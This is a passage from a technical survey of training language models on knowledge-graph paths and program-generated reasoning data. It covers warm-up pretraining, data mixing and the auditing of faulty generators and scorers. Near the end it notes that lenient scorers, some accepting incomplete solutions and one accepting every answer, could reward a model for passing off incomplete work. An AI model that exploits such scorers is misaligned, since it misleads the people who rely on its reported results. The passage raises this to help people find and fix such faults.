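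In *GraphWalker*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested new combinations differently, by letting the model look up triples in Freebase, a large general graph, while it answers, so that memory plays little part. They trained the model on 15,000 random paths, then on 6,000 worked solutions that recover from mistakes, and finally with RL. On questions whose paths had shapes absent from the 15,000, it gave exactly the right answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a model trained without the random paths. This is better evidence that path-sampled training teaches a model to combine facts in new ways, although the comparison model also had less training. The model needs the graph when it runs, so this isn't a training-only method.

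### Questions from outside the graph

It is much less clear whether these methods help on questions that were not generated from a graph. Dedhia and colleagues report that their model did better on other medical benchmarks than the model they started from. *Brittleness and Promise* (Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results with the same kind of graph.

Researchers trained models to judge paths through a knowledge graph because they expected checking a chain of reasoning to be easier than finding one. A program took medical terms from the notes of intensive-care patients and followed paths of up to two hops from each term. It labelled a path valid if it ended at a diagnosis the doctors had recorded. The models then learned to pick the valid path out of ten or out of two, or to complete a partial path.

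Training on one question format carried over unevenly to others. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained to pick one path from ten, its score on that task rose from 19 to 53 out of 100, measured by overlap in wording with the right answer. On the same measure, it also improved at finding all the valid paths among ten and at completing partial paths, but its score for picking one path from two fell from 79 to 33. A model that had learned which paths make medical sense should find it easier to choose from two than from ten.

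The researchers then asked the models to write down patients' diagnoses. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B, scored in the same way.

| Training | Picking one path from ten | Writing diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 21.1 |
| Picking paths, then RL | 85.0 | 13.0 |
| Average of two path-picking models | 62.4 | 21.7 |
| Writing diagnoses | – | 22.7 |

The model that was best at judging paths became the worst at diagnosis. On 251 exam questions about diagnosis, path training made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B, but it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 44.2% to 57.0%, more than training directly on exam questions did (50.6%). Gemma-7B also improved, but less than with direct training. Khatwani and colleagues reported the best of several path-trained models in each case, which slightly inflates the results.

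Kansal and Jha attribute the poor transfer to the lack of a curriculum that builds from short paths to long ones. That may be right, but they tested their own model only on ICD-Bench, so their results can't settle it. Their model also answered case questions in both training and testing, whereas Khatwani and colleagues' models learned to judge paths and then had to write diagnoses. The scoring was also strict, marking a model wrong for answering "Hyperkalemia" where the graph has "K excess", another name for too much potassium in the blood.

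### Replacing the facts with irrelevant ones

If a network improves after training on a knowledge graph, that doesn't prove the facts in the graph caused the improvement. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, tested this on five published systems from the BERT era. Each system finds the entities in a sentence, fetches triples about them and feeds these to the network with the text. Fu and colleagues replaced the matching triples with random ones from the same source, in both training and testing. The table gives F1 scores for some of the tasks.

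| System and task | No triples | Matching triples | Random triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, classifying entities | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| LUKE, answering questions about a passage | 90.9 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| BERT with WordNet concepts, classifying relations | 84.9 | 87.3 | 83.4 |

In the first three rows, random triples did as well as matching ones. Across 12 datasets the difference was generally under one point, and replacing the triples with random numbers worked about as well. The scores without triples come from earlier papers, so the last two columns are the fairer comparison. Fu and colleagues suspect that the networks couldn't interpret such large and complicated graphs and treated every triple as noise, and a little noise during training can improve a network.

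The last row shows their remedy, which replaced raw facts with short WordNet descriptions, such as that Grumpy Cat is a cat and a cat is an animal. This time the content mattered, since matching descriptions beat random ones by almost four points, and random ones did worse than adding nothing. So facts can help, but a small, clean set helped more than a huge one.

These systems received triples with every test question, so the experiment can show whether a network uses facts it is given but not whether it remembers them. The same control would still suit the newer methods. Ma and colleagues could have reconnected their triples at random before writing questions, and Kansal and Jha could have rewarded the model for naming entities from another question's path.

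They sorted the test questions by how many consecutive triples each shared with a training question. Accuracy was 82.0% on questions that shared none and 78.4% on the 1% that shared three. If the model had been answering from triples it absorbed in training, the questions with familiar triples should have been easier. The model probably already knew most of the medicine from its earlier training on general text, and the graph taught it how to use that knowledge or how to answer this kind of question. A company that wants a model to remember its own private graph can't count on the same result, because no earlier training will have supplied those facts.

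## Choosing when to add the data and how much, and checking its correctness

Anyone who trains a network on any kind of rule-generated data has to decide when in training to add it, how much to use, and how to find the faulty examples that a generator can produce in large numbers.

A developer can train the network on the data before any ordinary text, mix the data into later training, or train on it alone at the end. A developer who starts from someone else's pretrained model has only the last two options. Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data alone can make the model much worse at other tasks, as it did in the ScaleLogic experiments.

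### A warm-up before ordinary text

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) gave untrained networks a short warm-up on sequences from simple programs. Set lists some symbols and then repeats the list without duplicates, so "1 2 2" becomes "1 2". Union merges two lists and drops duplicates, and Sort puts a list in order. The symbols mean nothing, so the network learns no facts and only practises following a rule exactly. It then begins ordinary pretraining, keeping everything it has learned except its representations of the individual symbols, which have no counterpart among English words. LIME (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) had tried a similar idea for mathematical reasoning.

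A warm-up 0.1% to 0.3% the size of the ordinary data was enough to beat standard pretraining. Jiang and colleagues also measured how much ordinary data a warmed-up network needs to match the loss of one trained on the full amount. The table gives the results for small networks, the first two of which had 124 million parameters.

| Ordinary data | Full amount, tokens | Warm-up, tokens | Share of ordinary data needed |
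|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 655 million | 2.1 million | 55% |
| CodeParrot (code with comments) | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 67% |
| DeepMind-Math (questions in words and symbols) | 1.6 billion | 10.4 million | 86% |

After a warm-up of 82 million tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter network needed 66% of the C4 data and 75% of the CodeParrot data.

These savings come from a small improvement in perplexity, a measure based on the loss that is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the network is choosing between. When the 1.3-billion-parameter network trained on all the C4 data, the warm-up lowered its perplexity from 28.8 to 27.3, or about 5%. Late in training, the loss falls so slowly that an improvement of this size can save a third of the data.

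The lower loss on held-out C4 text and the result on the mathematics questions are also only in-distribution gains. Gains on tests of other abilities were smaller. The 1.3-billion-parameter network's accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair rose from 73.2% to 75.5%. A C4 network's accuracy rose from 37.3% to 38.2% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 27.6% to 28.3% on HellaSwag, which asks how a situation continues. Guessing would score about 25% on both. A 124-million-parameter network solved a few short programming problems after the warm-up, while the same network without it solved none in up to 80 attempts.

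The clearest evidence that the rules themselves matter comes from tiny networks. Jiang and colleagues trained some to find the value attached to a marker in a list of 30 pairs. Accuracy was 11% without a warm-up and 98% after a warm-up on correctly nested brackets. When they shuffled the warm-up sequences, which keeps the symbols but destroys the structure, the gain disappeared. A warm-up on the wrong rule can lower accuracy. Networks first trained to reverse lists scored 17% at sorting, against 83% for networks with no warm-up.

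### Whether the warm-up works at a larger scale

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested warm-ups on networks of 500 million to 7 billion parameters. Their main warm-up used interleaved brackets, where "( [ ) ]" is allowed. As a control, some networks trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text instead. At 3 billion parameters, brackets raised the average over ten benchmarks by 1.3 points, against 0.2 for the extra text. The gain lasted when the networks trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. On one mixture of web text, code and mathematics, the network warmed up on brackets averaged 62.3% after 63 billion tokens, while the network without that warm-up took 84 billion to reach 62.0%. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points.

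The warmed-up networks became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text, while their grammar scores rose and fell inconsistently, so the benefit probably has little to do with grammar. Closing a bracket requires looking back for the one that opened it, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this skill carries over.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used logic for the warm-up, which is closer to injecting rules in the usual sense. Their program builds proofs backwards from a goal, using 247 patterns of deduction, and renames the symbols at random. They trained a network with 254 million parameters to write the next step of each proof, then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. On 17 language tasks, such as changing the form of a word, it averaged 87.4%, against 77.3% without a warm-up, 80.3% after a warm-up on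 brackets and 76.8% after one on Set, Sort and Union. Its perplexity was only 1% lower than with no warm-up.

The ten-point gain is probably an overestimate. Cheng and colleagues kept a task only if at least one warmed-up network reached 80% on it, so they would have dropped any task that only the network without a warm-up had mastered. They also ran each condition once and did not test reasoning, even though the warm-up consisted entirely of proofs.

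Relying on single training runs is a serious weakness here. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, 2026) repeated the bracket warm-up in six languages, with three random seeds for each set-up. In 22 of the 48 set-ups with their smallest networks, the warm-up helped in some runs and hurt in others. It helped in all three runs in 20 set-ups and hurt in all three in six. English did best, with consistent gains in seven of its eight set-ups.

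### How a warm-up can be too long

Too much warm-up can make a network worse. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) tested warm-ups of 30 to 260 million tokens. Loss on ordinary text was lowest after about 500 training steps on interleaved brackets and about 1,000 on nested ones, and it rose with further warm-up.

Set appears to have a similar limit. Jiang and colleagues found that Set and Union helped most when the network had learned the warm-up task moderately well, though Sort kept helping as the network got better at sorting. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a Set warm-up lowered the 3-billion-parameter network's benchmark average by 7.2 points. They suggest Set is a poor choice because the network only has to remember which symbols have appeared, not where. But their warm-up used about a billion tokens, more than ten times Jiang and colleagues' largest, and far longer sequences.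 Either difference could explain the drop. A developer should therefore try several amounts, starting below 1% of the ordinary data.

### Mixing the data into supervised training

Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, compared four collections of program-generated problems as part of the data for supervised training. Two, Reasoning Gym and SynLogic, were built mainly for reinforcement learning. The third, Procedural Warmup, is a version of Jiang and colleagues' tasks. The fourth, also called Reasoning Core, is their own set of 50 generators, which cover subjects such as proofs, planning, tables and code.

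The ordinary training data were half educational web text and half Dolci, a dataset of instructions, conversations and worked reasoning. In each experiment, one of the four collections replaced 20% of the tokens. The number of training steps stayed the same, so the model trained only on ordinary data is a control with the same training budget. The longest runs used about 20 million tokens, of which 4 million came from the collection.

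The table gives average scores over five runs for SmolLM3-3B, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters. DROP is scored by F1, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers. DROP tests reading comprehension, often with counting or arithmetic, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning about text. ARC-Challenge is a harder set of school science questions, and BBH here covers only that benchmark's algorithmic tasks.

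| Training data | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BBH | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| With Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| With Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| With SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 | 42.9 |
| With Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 | 42.1 |

Reasoning Core raised the DROP score by 8.6 points and the other three reasoning scores by between 0.6 and 1.7. Over five runs, each smaller gain was a little more than two standard errors. Each of the other collections lowered at least two of the four reasoning scores.

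Part of the DROP gain may come from answer format, because DROP's answers are numbers, dates and short phrases, and Reasoning Core's generators also favour short answers. Sileo and colleagues guarded against this on the multiple-choice tests by scoring the full text of each option, but DROP has no options, and they did not run a format-only control. SynLogic and Procedural Warmup also use program-generated answers but did not raise DROP scores, which suggests that format is not the whole explanation.

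The last column concerns what Sileo and colleagues call retention, which checks whether a model gets better at reasoning but worse at other things. They measure it in two ways. The first is accuracy on 47 subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test, leaving out mathematics, formal logic and computer science because the generated problems might help with those directly. The second is the loss on held-out Dolci text, which has long answers, so a model that had become biased towards very short answers would do worse on it. The Dolci loss fell very slightly with every collection, and only Procedural Warmup lowered the MMLU score. At 20% of the tokens, the generated problems therefore did little or no damage to the model's other abilities.

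Procedural Warmup's results also bear on timing. Similar tasks helped Jiang and colleagues' untrained networks, but in Procedural Warmup they lowered three of the four reasoning scores of a model already trained on a lot of text. Such a model has probably already learned to copy and compare symbols. However, the two studies also differed in the model, the amount of added data and the ordinary data, and none of these studies tests the same problems at several points in training.

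#### Choosing the share and the tasks

Sileo and colleagues chose a 20% share of generated data, measured in tokens, after trying 10%, 20% and 40% with Reasoning Gym, so 20% may not be the best share for other data. In a test with 18 Reasoning Gym tasks, drawing 20% of the examples from a task supplied only 13.1% of the tokens, because the generated examples were shorter than the ordinary ones. Raising the token share to 20% gave better results on their development tasks in all 18 cases.

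Testing each generator separately and keeping only the best can give worse results than using them all. Sileo and colleagues kept the 50 Reasoning Gym tasks that had helped most on a development set. This selection improved results on LogiQA but did worse than the full collection on most other tests. Results from one model also may not hold for another. When they ranked SynLogic's tasks by how much each helped, the rankings for two sizes of the same model family matched on 94% of task pairs, but those for the smaller one and a model from a different family matched on only 35%, which is worse than chance. Small trial runs are useful if the trial model belongs to the same family as the final one.

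### Problems the model can partly solve

Task difficulty needs calibrating for each model. Sileo and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model in separate 300-step runs, each with one of 95 Reasoning Gym tasks mixed into the training data. Graded by each task's own scorer, the model got at least 0.9 out of 1 on six tasks and 0.05 or less on 45, and it never learned to count prime numbers.

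Tasks on which the model made little progress generally did little for its reasoning elsewhere. Surprisingly, tasks it had partly mastered seem to have helped more than those it had fully mastered, by about half a standard deviation, though the 95% interval for that difference reaches down to about zero. Sileo and colleagues suggest that a model can master a task by learning a small range of possible answers, which is of little use elsewhere.

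Another likely reason to adjust the difficulty during training is that the loss shrinks as the model improves. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. At 0.99 it is 0.01, so further examples of that task hardly change the model but still use up tokens. A developer should therefore raise a generator's difficulty as the model improves, and lower it where scores stay near zero.

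Tasks that describe a whole board or grid tended to make the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, even when the token share stayed the same. The length of their examples explained most of this effect.

Training on written-out working did not help either. Sileo and colleagues tried targets that recorded every operation of a standard algorithm, both for finding the shortest route through a graph and for parsing. The records were correct, but models trained on them did worse than models trained on the final answers alone, even with equal training budgets. This doesn't contradict Morishita and colleagues' gains from training on proofs, because a proof leaves out the dead ends that an algorithm's record includes. The result is a reason to compare targets with and without working before generating millions of either.

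### How often generators are wrong

Rule-generated data are supposed to be correct by construction, but they will be wrong if the program implements the wrong rule. Sileo and colleagues audited two collections built by others and confirmed serious faults in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine of SynLogic's generators, counting only faults that affect the default settings. They had corrected their own generators throughout development and did not audit the others blind, so the counts don't show which collection is best.

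One fault in Reasoning Gym's generator reversed a family relationship. Suppose Ben is married to Gita, and the question is how Gita is related to Ana, Ben's mother. The answer is daughter-in-law, but the generator stored "mother-in-law", which is Ana's relationship to Gita. SFT on this data teaches the model the wrong answer, and RL rewards that answer and scores the correct one as a mistake.

Most of the faults can be found by asking these questions about each generator:

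- Does the text determine the answer? One SynLogic generator swaps some objects for new ones and describes only the size and material of the replacements. It then asks about properties such as colour, which it chose but never mentioned. A Reasoning Gym template describes a woman's brothers and sisters, then asks about a man who has no stated connection to her. The best check is a second solver that works only from the finished prompt, with no access to the generator's internal data.
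- Does the scorer accept only correct answers? In Reasoning Gym's task about whether a cellular automaton comes to a halt, the scorer converts both the stored answer and the model's answer to a truth value. Python treats any text that isn't empty as true, including the word "False", so every answer gets full marks. The developer should feed each scorer nonsense, an empty answer, the answer to a different question and a correct answer with one small change.
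- Does the scorer accept every correct answer? Several Reasoning Gym tasks have more than one valid solution but give credit only for the stored one. For SFT, where the model needs a single target, the generator can follow a fixed convention, such as listing names alphabetically. The scorer should still accept the alternatives.
- Do the displayed constraints match the stored solution? Futoshiki is a number puzzle with "greater than" and "less than" signs between some of the cells. SynLogic's generator filled in the grid and then chose each sign at random, without looking at the numbers. Each sign is right half the time, so with four signs only one stored solution in 16 fits its own puzzle. A few lines of code that check the solution against the printed constraints would have caught this.
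- Is the rule itself right? Reasoning Gym's test for valid syllogisms left out one of the classical conditions, so it labelled some invalid arguments valid. Neither a check of the text nor a check of the scorer reveals this kind of fault, and somebody who knows the subject has to read the rules.

### An auditing procedure

Sileo and colleagues combined several kinds of review:

1. A strong language model reads each generator's code, sample prompts, stored answers and scorer, and reports anything suspicious.
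2. A cheaper model answers sample questions at the two easiest settings. An error on an easy question is more likely to be the generator's fault than the model's.
3. A stronger model examines every answer that did not get full marks, and a person then reviews the case.
4. The developers reproduce each confirmed fault, reduce it to the smallest example that shows it, and add that example to the automatic tests so that the fault can't return unnoticed.

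The second step examines only answers that lose marks, so it misses a scorer that gives every answer full marks. Overly lenient scorers may be more common than overly strict ones. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, found both kinds, but mostly lenient ones. In one set of 106 programming tasks, the scorers for 36 gave full marks to a known correct solution with one piece removed. These were tests, not training data, but a reward with the same weakness would train a model to treat incomplete work as good enough.

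An audit can also judge a checker's decisions instead of its code. Zouak and colleagues gave up on testing their checkers' code directly because it used shortcuts that were incomplete in theory but worked on the cases that arose. Instead, they reviewed 177 decisions by hand, including 76 rejected answers. It is important to sample rejected answers as well as accepted ones, because a checker that rejects good answers also gives the model a false signal.

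Rule-based checks and language models make different mistakes, so it helps to use both. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared them on simulated websites used to train agents. The rule-based checks were usually right when they reported a fault, but they missed many. A single review by a language model found more faults but also "repaired" more things that were not broken. A person should therefore confirm a fault before anyone changes the generator, as in Sileo and colleagues' procedure.
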